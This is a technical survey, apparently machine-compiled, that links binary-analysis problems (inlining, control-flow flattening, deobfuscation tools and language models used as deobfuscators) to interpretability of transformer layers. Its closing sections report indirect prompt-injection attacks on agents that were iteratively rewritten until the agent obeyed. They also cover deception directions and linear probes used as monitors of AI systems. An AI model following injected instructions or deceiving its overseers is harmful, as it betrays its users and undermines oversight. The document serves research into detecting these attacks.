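Binary similarity tools take one function and look for its counterpart in another program, often to check whether a product contains a known vulnerability. Most assume that functions match one to one. Jia and colleagues give a counterexample from the Linux kernel, where the vulnerable function `scm_send` has no counterpart in the binary. The compiler has put the code of `scm_send` inside `netlink_sendmsg`, together with the code of a third function that `scm_send` calls. A tool that compares whole functions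 gives `scm_send` and `netlink_sendmsg` a low similarity score and misses the vulnerability.

The size of the loss depends on how much inlined code the binary function contains. CodeCMR, a neural network that matches binary functions to source functions, ranked the right source function first in nearly 80% of cases when the inlined code was shorter than the function's own code. The rate fell to about zero when the inlined code was longer. Finding the inlined function itself is even harder. At optimization level O3, the vulnerability detector Vulseeker gave an average similarity score of 94% to functions unaffected by inlining, but 56% to vulnerable functions inlined into others.

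Abusabha and colleagues report a milder effect on six similarity models. Ordinary inlining lowered their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by 3.6% on average. But this test used only functions that still existed at every optimization level, so it left out those that inlining had eliminated. When the team searched the OpenSSL library for 12 functions with known vulnerabilities, inlining reduced the average ranking score by 69%.

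### Recovery methods

The oldest method is the byte signature, a record of the bytes in a compiled library function with gaps for addresses that vary. Abusabha and Hwang list FLIRT, the signature system in Hex-Rays, among that decompiler's main analyses. Signatures work well on ordinary compiled copies of known library functions, but they fail on inlined code. An inlined copy has no function start to compare with, and later optimizations change its bytes, so neither copy of `timeout` would match a signature made from the original.

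A more flexible approach looks for known patterns inside larger functions. The decompiler DREAM uses rules to recognize the bodies of common library functions, such as the string-copying function `strcpy`, and replaces those bodies with calls. The rules cover only the forms their writers anticipated. *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries* (2021) instead uses FUNCRE, a language model trained on decompiled code in which labels mark the inlined calls that Ghidra failed to recover. In one example, Ghidra recovers calls to `strlen` and `strcat` but shows an inlined `strcpy` as a series of pointer copies. FUNCRE can learn that such copies often come from `strcpy`. According to Abusabha and Hwang, FUNCRE becomes less accurate when the compiler has inlined several functions into the same region.

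These methods only find functions that someone has catalogued. One option for a program's own functions is ReIFunc, which identifies inlined functions by detecting repeated code fragments in a binary (*Towards an Oracle for Binary Decomposition Under Compilation Variance*, 2025). It doesn't require a catalogue, but it needs at least two copies that still look alike. The copies of `timeout` don't look alike, and a private function that is called only once leaves only one copy.

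Other tools compare graphs. Jia (2024), in *Cross-Inlining Binary Function Similarity Detection*, presents CI-Detector, which uses a neural network to convert each function's control-flow graph into a vector. It combines the scores of three models, one for each common way that inlining makes two versions of a function differ. It found 97% of matching pairs, and 81% of the pairs it reported were correct. Comparing graphs can still work when instructions and registers change, but it helps little when constants let the compiler remove branches, as with `timeout`, whose graph has a branch while each copy is a single basic block.

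A tool can also imitate the compiler by inlining functions in the unoptimized version before comparing it with the optimized one, but it has to guess which calls the compiler inlined. Jia and colleagues tested the rules used by Bingo, an early tool of this kind, and found that they missed nearly 40% of the functions inlined between O0 and O3. About three quarters of the inlining that Bingo did was unnecessary.

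### Searching for contained behavior

*Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026) changes the definition of a match. A host function, meaning one that has absorbed another function's code, matches the source function if it contains that function's behavior, whatever else it does.

Suppose a source function performs ten distinct operations and its host performs a hundred, including those ten. A symmetric measure divides the number of shared operations by the number found in either function, so the host scores 10/100, or 0.1. An unrelated function with ten operations, five of them shared, scores 5/15, or 0.33, and ranks higher than the host. If the measure instead divides by the number of operations in the source function, the host scores 1 and the unrelated function 0.5.

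The team's tool, SBIND, first decompiles the binary. It then describes each function, in both source and binary, by the longest path from its entry to each exit. Each path is a sequence of simplified operations. For example, reading a structure field and reading through a pointer both become "memory access", because decompilers often can't tell them apart. SBIND keeps text strings and the names of external library functions, since compilation preserves them.

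To compare a source path with a binary path, SBIND pairs up matching operations without changing their order. It gives each operation a weight, which is higher for rare ones, and chooses the pairing with the highest coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{M-0.1\,G}{W}.$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of the source path, and $M$ is the total credit for the matched operations, with identical operations credited at their weight. $G$ is the total weight of the unmatched binary operations between the first and last match, so the host's code before and after the inlined part does not lower the score. A further factor mildly penalizes long binary paths because they match more operations by chance.

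The last stage uses the calls between functions. If source function $g$ calls $f$, and SBIND's best match for $g$ is binary function $b$, then $f$ may be inside $b$. SBIND therefore raises the score of $b$ as a match for $f$ to at least 0.9 times its containment score, without the length penalty.

Yang and colleagues tested SBIND on 122 programs, compiled with GCC and Clang at O0 and O2 for four processor architectures. They removed the function names and ran 32,008 searches, each for one source function in one binary. SBIND ranked the correct binary function first in 77.87% of searches, compared with 45.69% for SBridge, the best previous tool. On 4,899 searches for inlined functions, SBIND scored 49.23% and SBridge 28.03%. Inlined functions made up 37.89% of the O2 searches that SBridge could answer, another sign that inlining is common.

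The team also built the method up in stages. The table gives the share of searches in which each version ranked the correct function first.

| Version | All functions | Inlined functions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric overlap of operations | 58.80% | 6.90% |
| Containment of operations | 56.66% | 47.76% |
| Containment along paths | 63.59% | 35.50% |
| With operations in order | 70.54% | 34.48% |
| With the rule for hosts | 72.97% | 48.91% |
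| Full method | 77.87% | 49.23% |

Almost all the gain on inlined functions comes from replacing symmetric overlap with containment. On these functions, the full method is only about 1.5 percentage points better than a simple count of contained operations. Paths and ordering help with functions that kept their boundaries. Containment on its own slightly lowers overall accuracy, because large unrelated functions contain many operations by chance.

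The lead over SBridge on inlined functions also depends on counting a tie for first place as a miss, as these figures do. If ties count as correct, SBridge leads by 55.38% to 49.85%, but in about half of its correct answers the right function shares first place with others. The answer key is also partly inferred, because a function missing from the optimized build is assumed to have been inlined into its nearest surviving caller.

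Small functions remain hard to find because their few operations are common in other code. `timeout` would be hard to find, since `job_limit` retains little more of it than a multiplication and an addition. Even a correct answer identifies only the host function, not where the inlined code begins and ends. An analyst also needs the missing function's source to search for it.

### Why decompilers leave inlined code in place

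Decompilers find most function boundaries from evidence that inlining destroys, such as the targets of call instructions and the standard code at a function's start and end. To restore an inlined function, a decompiler would have to decide which instructions belonged to it, undo their merging with the caller, and invent parameters to account for the differences between copies. ERASE, a recent system that Abusabha and Hwang review, attempts part of this by using a language model and symbolic execution, which runs code on unknowns instead of specific values, to find redundant inlined bodies and turn them back into calls. It depends on earlier stages of decompilation to recover the control flow and data flow accurately.

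Leaving the inlined code where it is avoids these risks and keeps the output semantically equivalent to the binary. *LeanBin* (Wodiany, Pop and Luján, 2024) explicitly takes this approach. It translates binaries into recompilable C without trying to recover all the original functions, because inlining can make that impossible. It starts a new function only where valid C requires one, for example where a jump crosses from one function into another. The resulting boundaries preserve the program's behavior but may differ from the programmer's.

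### Duplicated computation in a network

A transformer has no call instruction, and a later layer can't send a value back to an earlier one for processing. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 has learned to map a city to its country. This works when the prompt names the city, but if the model doesn't work out which city is meant until layer 10, it needs to have learned the same mapping again in a later layer. To the extent that language models duplicate computations like this, the copies resemble inlined functions, except that training produced each one separately, with different weights, instead of copying an original.

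Exact signatures could not find them. Even two MLPs that compute precisely the same thing can have different weights, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. If the non-linear function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, each neuron's scale is arbitrary too: for any $c>0$,

$$a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)=\frac{a}{c}\,\sigma(c\,w\cdot x).$$

An analyst could standardize order and scale, much as similarity tools standardize register names. But separately learned copies may also read from and write to different directions in the residual stream, and they will probably match only approximately.

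Graph matching could apply if the analyst knew which features each part of the network reads and writes. Two parts that both read "city" features and write "country" features would be candidates for a match. This requires the same feature to have the same label in every layer, which is a problem when researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer.

Matching by behavior seems more promising because it doesn't need the weights to correspond. The analyst could give both fragments the same cities, in the form each fragment's layer normally receives, and compare the countries they output. The comparison should measure whether one fragment's computation is contained in the other's, since an MLP does many other things at once and a symmetric score would penalize all of them. SBIND's results also suggest that a large layer may appear to contain a simple computation by chance, so the analyst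 should check where each fragment's input comes from and what uses its output.

Both teams measured inlining rates using debug information, which can show whether two pieces of machine code came from the same source function. A neural network has no such record. If two fragments agreed on every well-known city but differed on obscure ones, the analyst would have to decide whether to describe them as one function or two.

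## Control-flow flattening and compiler rearrangement

Control-flow flattening rewrites a function so that one dispatcher loop selects each next block using a state variable. It is meant to make code harder to reverse engineer, whereas compiler scheduling and inlining do this only as a side effect of making programs faster. Companies use flattening to protect their software from copying, and malware authors use it to slow down analysts. A common source of flattened code is O-LLVM, a set of extra passes for the LLVM compiler that can also replace simple instructions with complicated equivalents and insert branches that never run.

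### Flattening a loop

For a positive `n`, this function adds up the whole numbers from `n` down to 1:

```c
int sum(int n) {
    int s = 0;            // block A
    do {
        s += n;           // block B
        n--;
    } while (n > 0);
    return s;             // block C
}
```

In its control-flow graph, A leads to B, and B leads either back to itself or on to C. Flattening turns the three blocks into cases of a switch:

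```c
int sum(int n) {
    int s, state = 1;
    while (1) {
        switch (state) {
        case 1: s = 0;            state = 2;               break;
        case 2: s += n; n--;      state = (n > 0) ? 2 : 3; break;
        case 3: return s;
        }
    }
}
```

Case 2 sets `state` to 2 if `n` is still positive and to 3 otherwise. The function returns the same result as before, but its control-flow graph has changed. A and B both lead to the dispatcher, which leads to all three blocks. The edge from B to itself, which showed that B repeats, is gone. The only visible loop is the one through the dispatcher, which every flattened function has. The order of the blocks is now encoded in the values assigned to `state` instead of the graph's edges.

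*Control-flow Flattening Preserves the Constant-Time Policy (Extended Version)* (2020) defines the transformation as a rule for a small programming language. Let $L(c, n, m)$ be the list of cases for a piece of code $c$, where $n$ is the number of its first case and $m$ is the state it sets when it finishes. For two pieces of code in sequence, the rule is

$$L(c_1; c_2,\; n,\; m) = L(c_1,\; n,\; n+|c_1|)\cdot L(c_2,\; n+|c_1|,\; m),$$

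where $|c_1|$ is the size of $c_1$ and the dot joins two lists. The last case of $c_1$ therefore sets the state to the number of the first case of $c_2$. The whole program starts in state 1 and finishes by setting the state to 0, which stops the loop.

This rule numbers the cases consecutively, so an analyst could guess much of the order from the numbers. Obfuscators normally use arbitrary values such as 1516223301, and they often flatten much larger functions. *Decoupling is a Necessity* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a function with ordinary `for` loops that, once flattened, decompiles into a switch inside `while` loops nested 14 deep.

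### Recovering the order

*Automated Deobfuscation of Android Native Binary Code* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes DiANa, an early system for undoing these transformations in Android programs protected with O-LLVM.

DiANa starts by finding the dispatcher. In compiled code the switch is usually a chain of small blocks, each of which compares the state variable with a constant and jumps if they match. DiANa recognizes these blocks and records the constants.

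DiANa then separates the blocks that do the program's work from those that only route control. The working blocks all lead back to the start of the dispatcher, so DiANa traces backwards from there until it reaches a comparison block. It classifies every block it passes as a working block, along with the function's entry and returns.

DiANa next works out which state each working block writes. It checks whether the block chooses between two of the recorded constants, as B does with 2 and 3. If so, the block had two successors in the original program. DiANa then uses symbolic execution, which runs the code with unknowns in place of concrete values, from the working block through the dispatcher until it reaches another working block. For a block with two successors, it does this twice, forcing the condition to be true and then false.

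These runs supply the missing edges. In the example, A writes 2, which gives an edge from A to B. B writes 2 or 3, which gives edges from B to itself and to C. DiANa then removes the dispatcher and the state variable from the graph, since they are no longer needed. Finally, it merges blocks that the obfuscator or compiler had split.

A block may use a value that an earlier block left in a register. If DiANa started every run with all registers unknown, it would sometimes fail to determine which block the dispatcher jumps to next. It therefore saves the state in which it reached each block and starts the next run from that state. Kan and colleagues tested the effect of saving the state on a benchmark of 94 small programs. The table gives the average similarity between each control-flow graph and the original, where 1 means identical and anything below 0 means completely dissimilar.

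| Obfuscation | Before recovery | DiANa without saved states or merging | Full DiANa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 0.206 | 0.674 | 0.807 |
| Flattening with extra block splitting | −0.185 | 0.393 | 0.722 |
| All three O-LLVM techniques | −0.132 | 0.450 | 0.734 |

The simplified version stood in for an earlier method for desktop processors. It does reasonably well on plain flattening but loses many of the connections when the obfuscator splits blocks. Kan and colleagues also ran the original and recovered functions on 1,500 inputs each. The outputs always matched for plain flattening, and the match rate was 90% with block splitting. They attribute the mismatches to their test, which skipped function calls.

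### Static analysis, symbolic execution and traces

DiANa combines static analysis, which examines code without running it, with symbolic execution. A purely static tool can cover every block it finds, but it has to recognize the dispatcher first. No tool can recover the full control-flow graph of every program, because the problem is undecidable. *No Bit Left Behind* (2026) points out that missing edges are easy to overlook. A program rebuilt from an incomplete graph runs correctly until execution reaches a missing edge, then fails.

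Symbolic execution is more often applied to whole programs. A symbolic execution tool treats the inputs as unknowns and follows one path at a time. At each branch that depends on an input, it records the condition and uses a constraint solver to search for input values that would send the program the other way. In *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free*, Ollivier, Bardin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a small program that checks an 11-character password. The symbolic execution tool KLEE finds the password and explores every path in 0.03 seconds.

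The method's weakness is the number of paths it may have to follow. Even `sum` has a different path for each number of times B repeats, so a tool that follows complete paths could continue almost indefinitely. Working block by block avoids this because it needs only one short run from A and two from B. Obfuscators can also add paths deliberately. Ollivier and colleagues insert loops whose length depends on an input character, and each loop can multiply the number of paths by 256. Two of these loops were enough to stop KLEE from finding the password within the time limit, and they did not measurably slow the program.

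Solving the conditions can also become slow. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a solver took 7.5 seconds on the original program and 438 seconds on a protected version. That version combined flattening with virtualization, which replaces the program with custom bytecode and an interpreter for it, so flattening alone may slow the solver less.

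An execution trace avoids both problems by recording what the program does on a specific input. With `n` = 3, the trace of `sum` is A, B, B, B, C, which contains every edge in the original graph. With `n` = 1, it is A, B, C, and an analyst who saw only this trace would conclude that the function has no loop. The analyst can combine traces from several inputs, but must find inputs that exercise the missing edges.

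TraceLift (Fu and Gao, 2026) is a system that records a trace and then works backwards from the output through the data dependences. In `sum`, the returned value depends on `s`, and `s` depends on `n`. Nothing in that calculation uses `state`, which only determines where the dispatcher jumps. TraceLift can therefore delete `state` and all the routing code, and join the remaining blocks in the order they ran.

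An obfuscator can try to defeat backward tracing by creating a false dependence. For example, it can calculate a number that is always zero and add it to the output. TraceLift checks whether the value is zero on all its test inputs, and it can use a solver to prove that the value is always zero. In one test program, ordinary backward tracing kept all 17 instructions because of a false dependence, while TraceLift removed the six unnecessary ones.

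To find what a single trace missed, TraceLift uses the solver to look for an input that would take each remaining branch the other way. If the solver finds one, TraceLift runs the program on it and adds any new blocks to the graph. If the solver proves that there is none, TraceLift deletes the untaken side. A typical case is a branch that tests whether $x(x+1)$ is even, which it always is. The graph may still be incomplete, since an input that TraceLift never tries might change the target of an indirect jump.

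Fu and Gao applied TraceLift to 12 cipher and hash functions, each compiled at four optimization levels. It removed 59.8% of the executed instructions on average. For 11 of the 12 functions, the versions compiled at the second and third levels had the same number of instructions after the removal. In the twelfth, the third level had unrolled a loop, which increased the function from 86 instructions to 125, but TraceLift reduced the two versions to 33 and 31. So much of the difference between the layouts did not affect the output.

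### Language models as deobfuscators

Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether language models can undo flattening. Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) gave commercial models from March 2025 the assembly code of one short function with four branches, and graded each attempt by how much help the model needed (*Deconstructing Obfuscation*). GPT-4.5, o1 and Grok 3 undid flattening without help, and most of the others needed only hints. When the researchers combined flattening with O-LLVM's other two techniques, every model either produced nothing useful or failed so badly that an expert would have had to start again.

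*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 500 functions for each combination of obfuscation and compiler settings. D810 clearly did best on flattening alone. This rule-based add-on for the Hex-Rays decompiler traces the state variable and simulates the dispatcher, and it raised the textual match with the unobfuscated decompiler output from 27% to 83%. The best language model, a small one fine-tuned for deobfuscation, reached 49%, and the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 46%.

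However, rules only work on patterns that someone has anticipated, and the rule-based tools could not process combined obfuscation at all. On code obfuscated with six techniques at once, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% on the benchmark's measure of preserved meaning, and the fine-tuned model scored 58.3%. These scores are hard to interpret because the measure compares features of the code, such as function calls and return values, without running it, and flattened code scores 68% before any recovery.

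Mohseni and colleagues prompted models to find the dispatcher and its state variable, work out which states each block can set, rebuild the control-flow graph, and remove branches that never run. DiANa follows essentially the same procedure. Compared with a plain request, these prompts improved GPT-5's reconstruction of the graph by about 16% and its preservation of the program's behavior by about 20.5%.

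ReSource, a system by Zhou and colleagues, splits the task differently. A small model first predicts the function's skeleton, a sequence of `if`, `else` and `for` without the code inside them. ReSource also looks up similar distorted code in a database of known examples. A larger model then writes the source code from the skeleton and the retrieved examples. The team scored the result by using it to search 10,853 source functions and checking whether the right one appeared in the top five. The table compares ReSource with three other systems based on language models.

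| System | O1 | O2 | O3 | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 79% | 80% | 63% | 34% |
| DeGPT | 72% | 68% | 57% | 46% |
| FidelityGPT | 80% | 74% | 70% | 76% |
| ReSource | 82% | 79% | 83% | 84% |

LLM4Decompile, which was trained on ordinary compiled code, does well at the first two optimization levels but poorly on flattened code. Training on compiler output apparently helps little against a dispatcher. In ReSource, the skeleton helps more than the database on flattened code but less at O3. On flattened code, ReSource found the right function 67% of the time with neither, 81% with only the database, and 86% with only the skeleton. At O3, the skeleton alone raised the score from 68% to 70%, while the database raised it to 79%.

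The skeleton model was trained on the same kinds of obfuscation it was tested on, so these results don't show how it would handle a new kind. Finding the right function in a search also doesn't mean that the recovered code is correct.

Fu and Gao ran the recovered code, but for only 12 functions. Given raw disassembly and feedback on wrong outputs, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B recovered none of them. It still recovered none after TraceLift deleted the routing code, but recovered 10 when TraceLift also simplified the obfuscated arithmetic. It's unclear how much removing the flattening contributed, because they didn't test simplifying the arithmetic alone.

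The eleventh success came from checking intermediate values. Ciphers scramble their data in repeated rounds, so a small mistake in the first round makes the final output look random, and the model can't tell from it what went wrong. TraceLift compares the variables after each round with the recorded trace and reports the first round that differs. The one remaining function had a mistake after its loop, where TraceLift had recorded nothing.

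Most of the models in these studies are now well behind the best available, so the scores probably understate what language models can do. Supplying structure or intermediate values may also help less with newer models, but none of these studies tests that.

### Ordinary rearrangement and the goto debate

Ordinary optimization copies some blocks and merges others but, unlike flattening, does not hide their order behind a dispatcher. The copying and merging can leave a graph that no combination of `if` and `while` fits. Most decompilers then fall back on `goto`, a statement that jumps directly to a labelled line.

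Basque and colleagues argue that a decompiler should remove only the gotos that the compiler caused and keep the ones that programmers wrote. Good programmers do use gotos, and version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754 of them. Decompiler researchers, however, adopted the long-held view among programmers that gotos are a sign of bad code. DREAM eliminates every goto by repeating conditions, and another decompiler, rev.ng, does so by repeating code.

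To find out where the others come from, the team compiled 1,150 functions from Coreutils with GCC at its second optimization level and decompiled them with Hex-Rays. They then went through the compiler's intermediate files to find the step responsible for each of the 3,002 gotos in the output. Switching off one optimization, jump threading, reduced the number to 2,121, and switching off six more reduced it to 602.

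Jump threading saves the program from testing a condition whose result it already knows. Take this code, and suppose that none of the calls changes `urgent`:

```c
if (ready && urgent)
    start();
log_job();
if (urgent)
    notify();
```

If the first test succeeds, the second must succeed as well. The compiler therefore copies the code between them and jumps past the second test:

```c
if (ready && urgent) {
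    start();
    log_job();
    goto send;
}
log_job();
if (urgent) {
send:
    notify();
}
```

The same optimization produced the second call to `refresh_jobs` in the kernel example described earlier.

Basque and colleagues' algorithm, SAILR, reverses such changes. It first decompiles the function in the usual way to find the gotos. Near each one, it looks for two pieces of code that read and write the same locations and lead to the same place. It merges the two copies and puts the condition back after the merged code, which here restores the original five lines. It then structures the function again and repeats the process until nothing changes.

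Other optimizations merge duplicate code. If a function contains `return -1` in two places, the compiler may keep one and replace the other with a jump. SAILR undoes this by copying the shared code back. But programmers also write such jumps, typically to send every error to the same clean-up code at the end of a function. SAILR limits how much it copies so that these jumps can remain.

Some gotos arise because the compiler has information that the decompiler lacks. GCC uses the fact that the library function `error` returns only if its first argument is zero. A decompiler without this information adds an edge that the program can never take, so SAILR checks the argument at each call.

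Basque and colleagues measured closeness to the source by graph edit distance, the number of changes to blocks and edges needed to turn one control-flow graph into another, so a perfect match scores zero. Calculating this distance exactly is usually too slow for graphs with more than about 12 blocks, so they divided each graph into regions with one entry and one exit and added up the regions' distances, estimating those of the largest.

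The main test used 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages, with inlining switched off.

| | Gotos | Boolean operators | Function calls | Average distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.64 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.52 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 4,850 | 53,202 | 25.50 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 2,685 | 51,167 | 22.64 |
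| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 45.99 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.29 |

The results support the case against eliminating every goto. DREAM's output has seven times as many Boolean operators as the source, and rev.ng's has three times as many function calls. Both are much further from the source on average than SAILR's output. A minority of functions raise rev.ng's average, since its median distance of 8 is the same as SAILR's.

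The evidence that SAILR produces better code than its other rivals is weaker. Its output has less than half as many gotos as that of Hex-Rays, but the average distance from the source is almost identical. Phoenix, an older algorithm, leaves three times as many gotos as SAILR, yet its average distance is also almost the same. The measure may be partly at fault, since the estimated distance for one large function was 306 when the true distance was as low as 4. The team did not ask people to read the output, so it is unclear how much the removed gotos would have bothered them.

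SAILR's rules are based on one version of GCC, but they also work on code compiled with other versions and with Clang. On 433 Coreutils functions, SAILR left between 152 and 170 gotos, depending on the compiler, while Hex-Rays left about 450. With Microsoft's compiler the advantage nearly disappeared: SAILR left 12 gotos and Hex-Rays left 14, although that test covered only 45 functions from one library.

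Basque and colleagues also mention rare cases in which several optimizations combine to produce a control-flow graph that happens to look like ordinary structured code. The decompiler then produces a clean, goto-free function that doesn't match the source, and an analyst would see no sign of the mismatch in the output.

### A network has no dispatcher

In a single forward pass, a transformer runs its layers in the same order whatever the input is. It has no state variable that selects the next layer, though networks that rerun the same layers come somewhat closer to this. An analyst therefore already knows the order that flattening would hide, but still has to work out which parts of which layers belong to the same computation. That problem is more like the one posed by the copied and merged code that SAILR handles.

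Still, the way tools recover order from state is useful. A case's position in the switch doesn't show when it runs, so DiANa looks at what each block writes and which block responds to it. An analyst can similarly look at which features a layer writes and which later neurons respond to them, however far apart the layers are. TraceLift's shortcut of deleting the state variable is harder to transfer. It works because the variable is never used to calculate the output. The residual stream doesn't separate routing from data in this way, because everything a layer writes goes into the same sum.

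Combining traces has a closer counterpart in combining attribution graphs, each of which maps how features influenced a model's output on one prompt. A single graph can miss a connection, just as the trace for `n` = 1 misses the loop, and graphs from many prompts would show more. Merging graphs is harder than merging traces because a block of code has the same address on every run, while a feature's identity depends on the dictionary used to find it. The analyst would also have to search for suitable prompts without a solver to find them or prove that none exist.

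SAILR suggests studying the process that produced the code as well as the code itself. Basque and colleagues could switch off GCC's optimizations one at a time because its developers had written them as separate steps. Training has no such separate steps, but researchers can train and compare networks that differ only in depth or random starting values. If two networks perform the same steps but divide them among layers differently, the division is probably an accident of training, much as the extra `log_job` call is an accident of compilation. Any rules learned this way might apply only to networks trained similarly, as SAILR's results with Microsoft's compiler suggest.

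## The case for reading one layer at a time

A debugger can show a variable's value without showing which instruction wrote it. Researchers who analyze networks one layer at a time rely on a similar property. The residual stream is a running sum, so an analyst who reads it after layer 6 sees the total that the layers so far have contributed to a feature, without having to work out each layer's share.

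The architecture supports a stronger claim. Within one forward pass, later layers receive nothing from earlier ones except the stream. Let $H_\ell$ be the stream vectors at all token positions after layer $\ell$, and let $F_\ell$ be the rest of the network. Then

$$\text{output} = F_\ell(H_\ell).$$

So if the network has computed a result by layer $\ell$ and uses it afterwards, $H_\ell$ must contain that result in some form, however many layers helped to compute it. This argument doesn't require layers to be meaningful units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks don't naturally divide into architectural components such as neurons, attention heads or layers. A defender of per-layer analysis can agree and still treat a layer as a convenient place to look.

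The formula leaves two gaps. It covers every token position, whereas most tools read one position or an average over several. It also doesn't guarantee that a simple tool can read the information.

### Probes and layer sweeps

A linear probe turns a stream vector $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ shifts the threshold. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from $N$ examples, labels each one $y=1$ if it has the property and $y=0$ if it doesn't, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize

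$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right].$$

The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Anyone can check the result by running the probe on labelled examples that weren't used in training. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A layer sweep trains a separate probe at each layer on the same examples and compares their scores. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) did this for image models. Each probe learns its own direction $w$, so a sweep still works if the network represents a property along different directions at layers 5 and 20.

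In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested whether probes that read one layer at a time could detect these attacks in eight open-weight models. They labelled each point where the agent was about to respond by whether the latest tool result contained an attack. They trained the probes on eight combinations of task, attack and system prompt, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. In each model, the probe on the best layer scored between 0.934 and 0.979.

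The position of the best layer varied widely. It was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. No rule such as "use the middle layer" would have found it, even within one model family.

Dong and colleagues chose the layer to report by its test score, which inflates the result somewhat. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measures this inflation on other tasks. It probes twelve layers per model and picks the layer for each part of the test data using only the other parts. The best layer's accuracy exceeded this fairer estimate by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. If the effect is similar for injections, it doesn't change Dong and colleagues' result much.

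### A value that arrives at different times

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model works out that a place is in France. Some prompts name the city, as in "What currency do people use in Lyon?" Others describe it, as in "What currency do people use in the city where Victor Hugo died?" The second kind takes an extra step, because the model has to identify Paris first.

Suppose also that the model writes a direction $v$ into the stream with strength 1 once it has computed that the place is in France, and writes nothing along $v$ before that. It finishes this computation at layer 4 on the direct prompts and at layer 7 on the indirect ones. The analyst tests probes on 60 direct and 40 indirect prompts about France, plus 100 prompts about other countries.

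| Probe reads after | Strength on direct prompts | Strength on indirect prompts | Accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Layer 5 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Layer 7 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The probe at layer 5 misses all 40 indirect prompts and gets everything else right. On every prompt about France, the value is either complete or absent, although an accuracy of 80% suggests a noisy or half-formed representation. The model also doesn't gradually refine its answer on any single prompt, although the sweep suggests it does, because accuracy rises from 50% to 80% to 100%. Plotting the two kinds of prompt separately would show this.

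If the analyst had tested only indirect prompts, the probe at layer 5 would have done no better than guessing. The analyst might have concluded that the model never computes the country, when it does so two layers later. A negative result shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these examples, couldn't read the value at this layer and token position.

Here a sweep solves the problem, because a probe at layer 7 can detect $v$ on both kinds of prompt. But suppose the network cancels $v$ after using it, at layer 6 on direct prompts and at layer 9 on indirect ones. Then no single layer contains $v$ on both kinds. The probe at layer 5 still scores 80%, and the one at layer 7 now scores 70%. A probe that reads layers 5 and 7 together can score 100%, because $v$ is present in at least one of them on every prompt about France.

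Positive results can also mislead. A probe at layer 1 might learn to map the directions for "Lyon", "Nice" and "Lille" to the label "France". The probe would then be working out the country itself, much as a debugger can recover a missing variable from other values. Testing the probe on cities that weren't in its training data would help expose this.

### Readable information and used information

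Even a probe that generalizes to new cities shows only that the information is readable. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations in activations, which may not be the variables that cause the network's behavior. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about a feature on a six-level scale, and a successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. To support a claim near the top, a researcher must change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behavior.

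One such intervention deletes the feature from the stream. If $v$ has length 1, the edited vector is

$$h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

The researcher then runs the remaining layers on $h'$. Working at a single layer is convenient because one edit removes everything the earlier layers contributed along $v$. But the choice of layer matters as much as it does for probes. Deleting $v$ after layer 5 would have no effect for the indirect prompts in the example, because the model doesn't write $v$ until layer 7.

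Researchers can also add a direction. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover took the difference between average activations on deceptive and honest answers. In four models, this direction separated the two kinds of answer with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.97. Adding it during generation raised the share of honest answers from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, even though the model was prompted to keep lying. Later layers therefore respond to the direction when it is added, which is good evidence that it matters, though they might rely on other signals in an unedited run. Glover also mentions concurrent work that found readable deception directions with no such effect when added.

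Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a network can hold information without acting on it. They had a language model rewrite injected instructions until the agent obeyed them. On these successful attacks, the original probes still detected the signs of an attack almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B.

### Probes as monitors

Probes appeal to companies that monitor AI systems mainly because they are cheap to run. The model already computes its activations, so the monitor only has to take a weighted sum of them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes matched the performance of a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

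*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed for probes and for a separate classifier. In a model with 46 layers and stream vectors of length 4,096, probing every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Probing only one layer would take about 8,000.

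Several studies from 2025 found that such cheap monitors work surprisingly well:

- Goldowsky-Dill (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The paper still judges this insufficient as a robust defense.
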